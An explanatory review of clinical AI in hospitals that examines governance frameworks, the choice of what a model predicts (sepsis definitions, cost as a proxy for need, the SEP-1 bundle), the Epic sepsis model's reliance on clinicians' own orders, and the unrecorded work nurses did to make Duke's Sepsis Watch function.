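The alert gets this scrutiny only because it uses a predictive model. FAIR-AI excludes simple scores and rule-based tools if users can reasonably judge the tools' performance themselves, so a hospital could probably skip the review if it based the same alert on the NEWS score. But people can tire of an alert however it is calculated, and Duke's staff mostly dismissed the pop-ups based on NEWS.

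### How researchers made the frameworks

| Framework | Main material | What its developers report about its use |
|---|---|---|
| NASSS (Greenhalgh and colleagues) | A review that found 28 earlier frameworks; six case studies with 165 interviews and over 400 hours of observation | "Showed promise" in other programmes |
| Intervention ensemble (McCradden and colleagues) | A narrative review of regulations and reporting guidelines; the authors' experience | Not yet evaluated |
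| Clinical AI Sociotechnical Framework (Owoyemi) | 20 studies, an earlier study of a sepsis alert, and a survey of professionals | Agreement that the questions are relevant |
| FAIR-AI (Wells and colleagues) | A narrative review, 23 interviews and a half-day workshop with 33 people | About half of the tools rated low-risk |

NASSS has the most fieldwork behind it. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that programmes with complexity in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine. But the same researchers judged the programmes' complexity, followed how they turned out and built the framework from them. A framework will usually fit the cases it was built from, so these six programmes are weak evidence that it can predict how others will turn out. The researchers describe its wider use as "subject to further empirical testing".

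The checklist came from a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals anonymously over several rounds and see the group's results in between. Owoyemi recruited 65 people, of whom 35 completed the first round. All but one of the 45 draft questions were rated relevant by at least 80% of them. Owoyemi then cut the list to 34 questions, all of which passed a second round, and added one more.

This shows that the panellists agreed, but not that hospitals do better with the checklist than without it. Their agreement is unsurprising, since few professionals would call a developer's accuracy checks irrelevant. Only four of the 65 recruits were nurses, compared with 21 doctors, although nurses do much of the work that alerts create. The panellists' complaints are more informative. One wanted to halve the number of questions, and another warned that people "gloss over" long checklists.

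### Little guidance on involving practitioners

Evans, Bryant and colleagues, in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (2026), reviewed 32 frameworks for developing, evaluating or reporting on such decision support. Going by their descriptions, 13 of the 32 are based on the authors' opinions or experience and eight on large, documented consensus exercises. Four, all from government bodies, come with no account of how they were developed.

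Nine of the 32 frameworks make no recommendations about involving healthcare practitioners, and the recommendations in the other 23 are often vague. Guidance from the UK's health department, for instance, requires a product to be "easy to use" without explaining how to achieve or check this. None of the frameworks recommends involving practitioners in preparing the data or in monitoring a tool after launch. Yet practitioners know how their clinic records a diagnosis or when its staff tend to order a test, which a developer can't easily learn from the data alone. The formal reporting guidelines, which list what researchers should disclose when they publish a study, never treat practitioners as experts. This worries Evans and colleagues because developers may use these guidelines as instructions for doing the work.

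Owoyemi's checklist, which appeared after their search ended, has one question about engaging domain experts in data preparation and another about planning for continuous user feedback. These questions nominally fill both gaps, but a team could honestly answer "yes" to the first after one meeting with one physician.

### The capacity that governance frameworks assume

To follow guidance as detailed as FAIR-AI's, a hospital needs reviewers with data science training, a committee with authority to reject tools, and an up-to-date inventory of its AI. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that this takes considerable time and money, and that smaller health systems will probably need partners to handle high-risk tools.

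In *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, Tian (2026) argues that guidance from the World Health Organization, the FDA's regulatory pathways and ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) set out what governance should achieve, but depend on organisations being able to achieve it. Many hospitals lack that capacity and end up in what Tian calls the "pilot trap", in which a tool works in a pilot that depends on temporary funds or an enthusiastic individual, but never becomes part of routine care.

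Tian argues that hospitals develop most of this capacity by using AI and settling the disputes that arise. The evidence is an 18-month case study of a large hospital in Hebei, China, where a permanent AI laboratory was formally responsible for the hospital's AI tools. When clinicians were unsure how much weight to give one tool's recommendations at cancer case meetings, the hospital suspended it. The hospital then specified that the recommendations were advisory and set out who was responsible for what. Another tool, which takes patients' histories before appointments, stayed in use for over a year and recorded more than 24,000 interactions.

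A hospital plausibly cannot write some of its rules until a dispute shows that it needs them. But the study covered a single well-equipped hospital where the researchers worked, and continued use does not show that patients benefited, as Tian accepts. Learning by doing also exposes patients to a tool while the hospital is still working out how to control it. Tian partly meets this objection by insisting that authorisation and accountability be in place before clinicians start using a tool. Tian therefore disagrees with conventional governance frameworks mostly about how much else a hospital needs at the start.

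### Has anyone compared hospitals with and without a framework?

No published study appears to have compared hospitals that used one of these frameworks with similar hospitals that did not, either on patients' health or on how long their tools stayed in use. According to Tian, researchers rarely study governance and clinical outcomes together.

Researchers mostly use the frameworks to organise their findings. *Understanding the integration of artificial intelligence in healthcare organisations and systems* applied NASSS to AI at a Canadian academic centre, and *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care* used its seven domains to organise both the interview questions and the results. Answers to questions organised this way will tend to fit the domains, so this can't count as a test of NASSS.

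The number of frameworks keeps growing. *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts* condensed 44 papers into 28 criteria. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reviewed existing frameworks and produced a new one. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study in a heart and chest surgery intensive care unit, compared three frameworks with its own.

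It would be difficult to compare hospitals fairly, because those that can staff a FAIR-AI review probably also have more nurses and better data, so their patients might do better even without it. Randomising hospitals would deal with this, but researchers would have to recruit many that were installing the same tool. Tian proposes following several hospitals over a long period and recording how their governance develops and what happens to patients.

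Defenders of frameworks can reply that this is the wrong standard. Greenhalgh and colleagues intend NASSS to "guide conversations", not to be a checklist, and they doubt that randomised trials can capture how people, technology and organisations affect one another. On this view, a framework succeeds if it helps a team notice a problem it would otherwise have missed, such as the night nurse having no time to see the six patients.

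This is a good defence of Sittig and Singh's dimensions, and of NASSS when researchers use it to describe a case. It works less well when NASSS is used to predict which technologies are unlikely to last, as Greenhalgh and colleagues also propose. Testing those predictions would not require a randomised trial. Teams could rate projects before launch, and someone else could check a few years later which ones had survived.

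The defence is weakest for FAIR-AI, because its ratings help decide which tools reach patients. Wells and colleagues accept that the questions may need changes before different reviewers rate tools consistently. A health system could check this consistency cheaply by having two reviewers rate the same tools separately. It could also count how many of the tools that passed as low-risk, about half of the total, later caused harm.

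## How does the choice of problem decide whether a model helps?

Developers have usually decided what a model predicts before a governance committee reviews it. A hospital may ask for "help with sepsis", but before developers can train a model, they have to specify a target (the event to predict), a population, a time to make the prediction and an action that somebody will take in response.

Developers could predict which emergency patients will meet a definition of sepsis within four hours, so that a nurse can call the physician. They could instead predict which patients already under treatment will miss a step, so that a nurse can remind the team. The first project uses staff time to find patients, while the second uses it on patients already found. Choosing between them means deciding whose problem comes first and which mistakes the hospital can tolerate, which can't be done by comparing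 the models' accuracy.

### Predicting cost when the aim is to meet need

The clearest example of a badly chosen target comes from outside sepsis. US health systems used an algorithm to select patients for care management, which gives extra help to people with complicated illnesses. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for health need, and the programme enrolled too few Black patients. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) includes this among 28 cases in which AI did well on a measure and badly in use.

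Spending depends on how ill people are and how much care they manage to get. Imagine two patients with equally severe heart failure. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, it enrols only the first, even if both predictions are exactly right. Where Black patients more often struggle to get care, the programme will pass over them more often than other equally ill patients, whether or not the model uses race as an input. Better data would not fix this, because the model would only predict spending more precisely.

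There were reasons to choose cost. Insurers record it for everyone, sicker people cost more on average, and an insurer that wants to control spending has a reason to predict it. But a programme meant to help the sickest patients was choosing them by a measure that suited the insurer's goal. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose that evaluators write down whose goals a system should serve before anyone picks a measure.

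### Which sepsis should the model predict?

Sepsis is harder to measure than the cost of a patient's care because experts disagree about who has it. Duke's developers had to "articulate a ground truth where in fact there was none", as Sendak and colleagues put it.

Sepsis has several official definitions because organisations wrote them for different purposes. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one model against three of them. They ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Sepsis-3, which researchers mostly use, requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. The version of SEP-1 in the study requires signs of body-wide inflammation and organ failure. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers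 for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis nationally, requires a blood culture, sustained antibiotics and organ failure.

| Definition | Main use | Visits that met it | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting of hospital quality | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

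Every row used the same patients and scores, yet a vendor could honestly advertise 0.94 and a critic cite 0.85.

The choice of population matters as much. About two thirds of these visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. A model can easily rank them below sicker patients, which raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. That figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know which newly admitted patients to worry about.

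Two of the three definitions, Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event, also depend on what clinicians do, because they count a patient only if somebody took a culture and gave antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* acknowledges that its results therefore leave out any sepsis that nobody treated. If a model flags a patient whose sepsis the staff never recognise, the evaluation records a false alarm. Hospitals buy these models largely to catch such patients, but the standard labels can't show whether the models catch them.

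The recorded time of onset may also be too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read summaries of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A model that always predicted Sepsis-3 four hours ahead would therefore alert clinicians, on average, three hours after they wanted to start treatment. The survey covered only eight cases, and the true gap could be smaller because clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a summary for a survey than they would on a busy shift.

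### Does completing the SEP-1 bundle save lives?

Duke's team took its objective from the federal performance measure, so success meant completing more bundles. This was practical because the hospital already reported the figure, clinicians knew the steps, and the government had an interest in the result. But meeting this objective helps patients only if completing the bundle improves their health.

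Ford, Morrison and colleagues, in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (2025), looked for every study of the complete bundle and found 17, none of them randomised. Twelve compared patients who received the bundle with those who did not. Five of these found lower mortality in at least some patients, and seven found no significant difference. The other five studies compared mortality before and after hospitals adopted SEP-1, and only one found an improvement. The reviewers judged that no study had a low risk of bias, and they found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that the bundle lowers mortality.

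The best evidence for the bundle is a study of 245,740 Medicare patients by Townsend and colleagues, which Ford and colleagues include. Among matched patients, mortality was 5.7 percentage points lower in those who received the full bundle. If the bundle caused that difference, it would save about one life for every 18 patients. A smaller study of septic shock also found lower odds of death. Several medical societies and patient groups support SEP-1 because they believe it has made staff more aware of sepsis and improved outcomes.

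However, staff find it easier to complete the bundle for patients who were more likely to survive anyway, and matching on billing data may not correct for this. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* reports that in the chart review by Rhee and colleagues, adjusting for age, other illnesses and severity removed only part of the bundle's apparent benefit. The rest disappeared once the researchers also accounted for signs of a complicated case, many of which they could find only by reading the notes.

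Comparing whole hospitals over time avoids part of this problem, because it includes every patient, whether or not staff completed the bundle. One such study in Ford and colleagues' review covered 51,810 patients at 11 hospitals. It estimated that SEP-1 changed mortality by 0.1 percentage points, with a range of uncertainty from a fall of 0.9 to a rise of 1.1. Another, at 114 hospitals, also found no change. But a federal rule may change bedside care only slightly, in which case these studies would find no effect even if the bundle were useful.

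None of this means that antibiotics don't work in sepsis. SEP-1 is all-or-nothing, so a patient who gets antibiotics immediately but has a repeat lactate test late counts as a failure. The bundle may well combine steps that save lives with steps that make little difference. Bundle completion is a reasonable check on whether a tool has changed what staff do, but a poor main goal, because a hospital could reach it without any more patients surviving.

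The choice of SEP-1 also affects people who don't have sepsis. The Infectious Diseases Society of America has objected since 2020 that the measure encourages overdiagnosis and unnecessary antibiotics. In August 2023 the government announced it would tie payment to hospitals' performance on SEP-1. Two months later the society and five other organisations recommended replacing the measure with ones based on patients' outcomes. A hospital that builds a model around the bundle sides with the measure's supporters, even if the model's developers didn't intend that.

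### The Epic Sepsis Model and clinicians' own suspicions

Epic's first sepsis model shows how the choice of moment can go wrong. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). They measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported at least 0.76. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

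Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Dutta and colleagues report that an independent study that also used diagnosis codes found an AUROC of 0.83. That study was at another hospital, so the definition may not be the only reason for the difference, but the result suggests that Epic's figure was accurate for a target that matters little at the bedside.

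Timing was a more serious problem. A physician who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and the model reads that order in the chart. The first version also used antibiotics as an input. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this mattered on 77,582 stays, again at Michigan. It treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician had recognised the problem. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

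| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the sepsis model ranked patients no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that some of its inputs reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, 2024).

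This is probably right, but it doesn't explain the whole drop. Early in a stay, the chart contains less information of every kind. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off earlier, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough estimate, more than half of the drop would have happened even if Epic's model had not been picking up clinicians' suspicions.

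The method may also exaggerate the contrast. The researchers took the highest score in each patient's window, and a longer window gives a model more chances to produce a high score. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition five hours after arrival, so their early windows were short, while many patients without sepsis had windows of several days. Over the whole stay, patients with sepsis had the longer windows because they stayed in hospital about three times as long. The true decline is therefore probably smaller than the measured fall from 0.87 to 0.47, though there is no evidence in the data that the model was useful before clinicians acted.

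Epic released the second version in 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients, and it does much better on this test. In the multicentre validation, its AUROC before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order was between 0.80 and 0.90. At each health system, that was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than its AUROC before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. When the model correctly flagged a patient, the flag typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system.

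Some doubts remain. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model also sent live alerts during the study, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics used to identify cases. Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the model silently. They report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. For Sepsis-3, however, the AUROC held up before the first culture or antibiotic order but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 before the first lactate order. The fall is hard to interpret because another measure of accuracy improved at the same time, which suggests that the cut-off had changed the mix of patients being compared.

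The second version is clearly the better model, but in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first, compared with 95 using the second.

### Would the clue exist when the model is needed?

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this experience to propose a test for any clinical model. A hospital should check whether the information behind a model's performance exists when staff most need help. If it doesn't, or if another hospital would record it differently, the model needs a separate evaluation under those conditions.

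Developers already check for leakage, which occurs when a model uses information from the future, such as a discharge code that staff assign days later. But these checks don't detect when a model relies on a physician's existing suspicion of sepsis. Suppose a physician orders a lactate test at 2:00 and the model produces a score at 2:10. The order is already in the chart, so the model may use it, and a leakage check finds nothing wrong. But if the hospital bought the model to warn staff before anyone suspects sepsis, the score that matters is the one from 1:00, when there was no order. Testing the model at a second hospital won't necessarily reveal the problem either, because physicians there order lactate tests for the same reason.

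To apply the test, the evaluators first state when staff will use the model. They then find out why each important input is in the chart, for example because of routine monitoring or because someone suspected a problem. If the model is meant to work before staff recognize the condition, the evaluators choose an observable sign of recognition in advance, count only the predictions that came before it, and repeat the analysis with other plausible signs.

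Deleting orders from a model's inputs does not remove every sign of clinicians' suspicions. A worried nurse measures blood pressure more often, so the number of readings can also reveal suspicion. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and records of the care team's actions, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. These models performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

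The inputs to Duke's model included clinicians' actions, so some of the information it relied on would be missing for a patient whom nobody yet suspected of having sepsis. The high AUROC in the Ohio hospitals doesn't resolve this, because the researchers there did not restrict the analysis to the time before clinicians recognised sepsis. The objection hardly applies to the other half of Sepsis Watch, which tracked treatment after a physician had agreed to it, because staff had already recognised those patients.

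Yang and colleagues' article is a proposal and contains no new patient data. The test also depends on finding a good sign that the physician has recognized sepsis. A physician may suspect sepsis long before writing anything down, so a model that flags it before the first order has not necessarily done so before the physician suspected it. Some emergency departments, however, routinely order lactate for many patients, so the first order may come before any suspicion, and the test would be too harsh on the model. Still, a hospital can apply the test to its own records before launch, and it would have exposed the weakness of Epic's first version.

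The missing clues matter most where care is already weakest. An understaffed hospital that orders fewer tests gives such a model less information, and its patients most need somebody to notice that they are deteriorating.

### How many outcomes could the predictions prevent?

Even a model that passes this test may prevent little. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) explain that the number of true positives, the cases in past records that the model would have flagged, is a ceiling on how many outcomes its alerts could prevent. If treatment cuts every flagged patient's risk to the same fraction *ρ* of what it would have been, the number prevented is (1 − *ρ*) × true positives. A treatment that halves the risk would prevent 50 outcomes with a model that finds 100 cases, and 40 with a model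 that finds 80. Under that assumption, the more sensitive model is also more useful.

The assumption often fails, because patients differ in how much an alert can do for them. Take 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will develop sepsis. In 30 of the 50 the infection is obvious, and staff are already giving antibiotics as fast as they can, so an alert changes nothing. The other 20 look well enough that nobody is worried. For them, an alert brings treatment forward and prevents sepsis half the time. Three models each flag 200 patients:

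| Model | Obvious cases flagged | Unnoticed cases flagged | Sensitivity | PPV | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 80% | 20% | 5 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 80% | 20% | 10 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 50% | 12.5% | 10 |

Models A and B look identical on past data, but B prevents twice as many cases as A. Model C looks clearly worse than A on past data, but it also prevents twice as many cases as A. A hospital that chose by sensitivity and PPV might buy A. A developer who rewards a model for finding cases of any kind will tend to produce a model like A, since obvious cases are easier to predict. Similarly, Schuler and colleagues point out that patients who are too ill for treatment to help may have the highest risk scores and the least to gain.

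When a model scores patients repeatedly, researchers cannot tell from past records how its later alerts would have performed, because an earlier alert could have changed the patient's care and the rest of the stay. Schuler and colleagues find that counting only each patient's first alert still gives a valid ceiling on the number of outcomes the model could prevent. It also gives the correct workload, provided that staff ignore later alerts. To learn how many outcomes a model actually prevents, researchers need to compare patients whose clinicians receive the alerts with similar patients whose clinicians do not.

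A hospital can at least estimate a model's maximum benefit more realistically by checking which flagged patients staff were already treating. Wong and colleagues did this for Epic's first model. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, but 660 of those 843 had received antibiotics in time. That left 183 patients for whom an alert might have sped up treatment, out of 6,971 flagged hospital stays, or one in 38.

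## Whose cooperation does a clinical AI tool need, and does early involvement secure it?

Even a model that flags the right patients at the right time helps nobody until several people act, and most of them can withhold their help without openly refusing. A nurse can put off a phone call, and a physician can take the call and order nothing. Managers decide whether anybody has paid hours for the extra work. IT staff control access to live patient data, and the health record vendor largely determines what software can run inside the record. Patients provide the data and often must also agree to a test, travel to an appointment or accept a treatment.

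In *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation to describe how Duke's sepsis team tried to win over most of these groups before launch. The team planned to "loop in stakeholders" from the beginning, and found that managers responded to statistics while front-line clinicians found individual cases more convincing, partly because they could recognise an oversight they might have made themselves. Physicians feared for their autonomy and worried that nurses would have to interpret the tool without the right training. Fitting the tool into the hospital's IT systems also caused unexpected delays, which the emergency department's support could not have shortened.

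The team needed a good model as well as good relationships. The project's technical lead told Elish that the team could not have built trust through relationships if the model had not outperformed the alternatives on test data.

### Repair work at Duke

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) studied the tool once it was in use. They argue that a new technology breaks existing routines and relationships, and somebody has to mend these before the technology can work as intended. They call this repair work, and the rapid response nurses did most of it at Duke.

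The most obvious disruption was to the chain of command. Nurses had to phone senior physicians they often did not know, in another part of the hospital, about patients they had not seen. In *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (reprinted 2023), Hao reports that one nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" Royer (2020), in a summary of the study, explains that managers saw the emergency department as the main place to diagnose sepsis, while physicians there did not see the disease as a priority. These physicians were busy with broken bones and psychiatric crises, and some considered the calls a nuisance or an intrusion on their judgement.

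When the nurses called, physicians asked why the model had flagged the patient, and the nurses had no answer. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. So the nurses began reading the chart before each call. They also learned which times of day to avoid. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* reports that they drew on their knowledge of staff schedules and asked physicians how they were to gauge their mood before raising the alert. Head nurses held pizza parties to build enthusiasm among their colleagues, and the project's leaders kept senior clinicians informed of results to win their support for the tool.

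Some of this repair may have delayed patients' care. Hao reports that the nurses decided to make one call a day about several high-risk patients together, when the physicians were least busy. But the model predicted sepsis within the next four hours. If it flagged a patient at eight in the morning and the nurse mentioned this at two in the afternoon, that window would already have passed. Duke's own descriptions say the nurse telephoned about each patient, so batching may have been less common than Hao's article implies. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) argues that researchers usually blame such problems on design and neglect how users' own actions may produce them. A batched call would be a good example, since it makes it easier for the nurse to work with the physician but could delay the patient's care.

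Staff who lacked explanations also came up with wrong ones. Elish found a nurse who wrongly believed that the system searched the record for keywords. A doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Mark Sendak, one of the project's leaders, told WIRED that findings like these were more concerning than expected. The team changed its training and documentation after feedback from the nurses.

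Royer adds that Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because of the alerts or because the nurses' calls kept sepsis in physicians' minds. The ethnography can show in detail what the nurses did, but it can't settle this question because nobody ran Sepsis Watch without their repair work to see whether it would have failed.

### Why nobody counts this work

The patient's chart contains orders, results and treatments, and the Sepsis Watch app shows whether a nurse has moved a patient's card. Neither shows how long a nurse read before calling a physician, or that the nurse decided to wait until the physician had finished with a trauma case. If reading and calling took ten minutes for each of the roughly 21 patients a day on the nurses' list, the work would have taken three and a half hours a day, or nearly 1,300 hours a year. A hospital that budgets only for software and developers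 will leave those hours out.

Elish and Watkins connect this with status. They argue that people who work on AI value invention and theory, "typically elite and masculine forms of work", and overlook the daily labour that makes a system function. Repair is also hard to see once it succeeds. When the calls go smoothly, the tool looks as though it always fitted, so a manager at the next hospital sees no reason to pay for the nurses' time.

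Elish told WIRED that such projects will fail if the technology gets all the resources, and Sendak agreed. Both were generalising from a project that had kept going. *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, Ruckenstein's study of the aftermath of Apotti, a Finnish health data platform, describes a case where repair went badly. It draws on documents and discussions with doctors, whose workflows were persistently disrupted. Ruckenstein describes "corrective clicks", "workflow fixes" and "cosmetic repair". None of these restored stability, and the organisation learned little from them. Apotti is far larger than a sepsis alert, and the trouble did not come from an AI model, but the case shows that staff can keep compensating for a system without ever making it work well.

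Hospitals can also reduce the repair work by choosing a different person to relay the alert. Goshen Health, a US health system, has run a sepsis alert since 2022. Infection Control Today (2026) reports that, after some trial and error, Goshen chose unit secretaries to receive it because they are always at their workstations. Secretaries have less authority than nurses and aren't trained to interpret charts, but the reason for Goshen's alert is known from the start because it follows fixed rules. It fires when the record shows an infection, at least two signs of body-wide inflammation and signs of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. Duke's nurses had to find the reasons for a score that came without any, which takes clinical skill and makes the tool more expensive to run.

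### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*. In the existing system, a nurse assessed each photograph of the retina and sent it to an ophthalmologist. Google worked with the ministry to equip 11 clinics with a deep-learning system that could assess the photographs on the spot. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used it in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

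WIRED reports that the system detected eye disease with about 90% accuracy, but in the clinics it rejected more than 20% of images because of problems such as variable lighting. Refusing to grade a poor photograph avoids a possible wrong result, but the patient may then need to see a specialist, which can mean a long journey and a day without pay. *Human-centered design and evaluation of AI-empowered clinical decision support systems* (2023), a review that covers the Thai study, lists further obstacles. Nurses had to obtain patients' consent, which added to their work, and internet connections could be slow or unreliable. The nurses also worried that a false positive would burden a patient physically, emotionally and financially.

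The nurses saw advantages too. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to read the photographs, and some expected to learn from the system. According to the review, they also hoped it would help with "power dynamics", presumably because a machine's result would support a nurse's opinion. At Duke, by contrast, the nurse had to persuade others to take the machine's result seriously.

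*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, found that the model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system or the wider screening process referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons including disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. If Thailand met its 60% screening target and referred people at the same rate, about 850,000 people a year would need a further appointment, or about 4,250 for each of 200 retinal specialists. Other eye doctors could see many of them, and reading 2.7 million photographs by hand would be no easier. Still, the country would need far more appointments before faster screening could save much sight.

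The Thai fieldwork also shows a limit to asking people in advance. The nurses knew their rooms and their internet connections, but before the trial they had never seen software reject a photograph, so they might not have thought to mention the lighting. Beede concluded that developers need to understand how such tools work in context before the tools are widely used. A developer could have found the lighting problem by taking the camera and model to one clinic for a day.

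### Does involving clinicians early work?

Most advice on clinical AI recommends involving users early. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues looked for evidence that this makes clinicians more likely to accept and use a tool (*Does Involving Clinicians in Decision Support Development Facilitate System Use Over Time?*, 2023). They found 23 hospital studies of tools that clinicians had helped to develop. None compared tools developed with and without clinicians, or different ways of involving them. Only 13 gave details of who took part, six described the participants' role, and four reported how often they met.

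Two studies discussed the effect of involvement. In one, clinicians felt more ownership of the system, and in the other, they wished they had been involved earlier and more intensively. Ten of the 23 studies found that clinicians considered the tool easy to use. Yet clinicians still reported poor displays, awkward workflows and irrelevant recommendations, both soon after launch and years later. These problems don't show that involvement is useless, because the reviewers included only tools that clinicians had helped to develop and so couldn't tell how much worse the problems would have been without their help.

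Some cases suggest that a well-liked or carefully designed tool can still go unused. The 2023 review of human-centered design includes an Austrian tool for predicting delirium that hospital staff rarely used, although they rated it positively for ease and usefulness and did not find it burdensome. *Acceptance and barriers pertaining to a general practice decision support system* (Arts, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool for Dutch family doctors that was meant to avoid the known faults of earlier ones. It was unobtrusive and responded in real time, but usage was low. Clinicians may see no reason to open a tool even when they have no complaint about it.

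These problems may persist because clinicians' needs change after the design meetings end. In *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (2025), Newton and colleagues sorted the findings of 67 papers by the time since each tool's launch. In the first six months, clinicians complained about missing instructions, lost time and tools whose workings they could not see. Between seven and twelve months, they had become more skilled and began to notice inaccurate input data, delays in care and new kinds of error. From two to five years, they often weighed the recommendations against their own experience and rejected those that did not fit. Workarounds for a tool's limitations appeared mainly after five years.

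A physician at a design workshop can't object to faults that show up only after months of use. In two of the cases, changes to related hospital software also disrupted a tool's workflow, once more than five years after launch. Staff turn over as well, but only one study considered this, and none examined how new employees took up an existing tool. Newton and colleagues found no mention of any part of the implementation process, such as collecting user feedback, in studies conducted more than two years after launch, which they take as a sign that hospitals rarely keep such efforts going.

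That inference is plausible but not certain, because researchers may have stopped asking. Nearly half of the review's data points come from the first six months, and few come from later than two years. The reviewers also compared different tools at different ages rather than following the same tools over time. Clinicians may seem more discerning after several years partly because hospitals have removed the tools that clinicians disliked. Only 13 of the 67 papers were about tools based on AI or machine learning alone, so the timetable may differ for models whose performance changes.

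The most recent review to focus on AI, *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), does little to fill the gap. The reviewers screened 10,875 articles and found 13 about tools in real use, nine of which explicitly reported what had helped or hindered them. They identified 16 barriers and 12 facilitators. Half of the facilitators, but none of the barriers, concerned the implementation process, including assessing clinicians' needs and engaging staff. Individuals' characteristics, such as their skills and motivation, appeared only as barriers.

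This is weak evidence for early involvement, because project teams might well credit their own efforts and blame reluctant users whatever had happened. The sample is also small and old. It includes only 13 studies, one of them from 2002, the search ended in May 2022, and the definition of AI included rule-based systems. The reviewers acknowledge that failed projects are probably underrepresented. If hospitals that consulted their staff and still abandoned the tool never published their results, consultation will look more effective than it is.

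The case for involving clinicians is stronger when the aim is to learn specific facts that developers need and can't get from past records. Duke's nurses discovered that physicians wanted reasons, and the Thai nurses recognised how a false positive would affect a patient. But nobody has yet tested whether early involvement secures cooperation better than, say, paying for the extra nursing hours.

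### Consultation and power

Someone can be useful to a project without having control over it. For *AI Comes for Nursing*, an AI Now Institute report, Wells and Park (2026) held focus groups with nurses and examined a scheduling tool, a patient-monitoring device and a charting application. They open with a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who works a shift she had asked to avoid because she can't find anyone able to override the scheduling software. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to fit untested tools into their work with no guidance about who is responsible for errors. They think asking whether a tool meets technical benchmarks is not enough, because AI also shifts power in the workplace.

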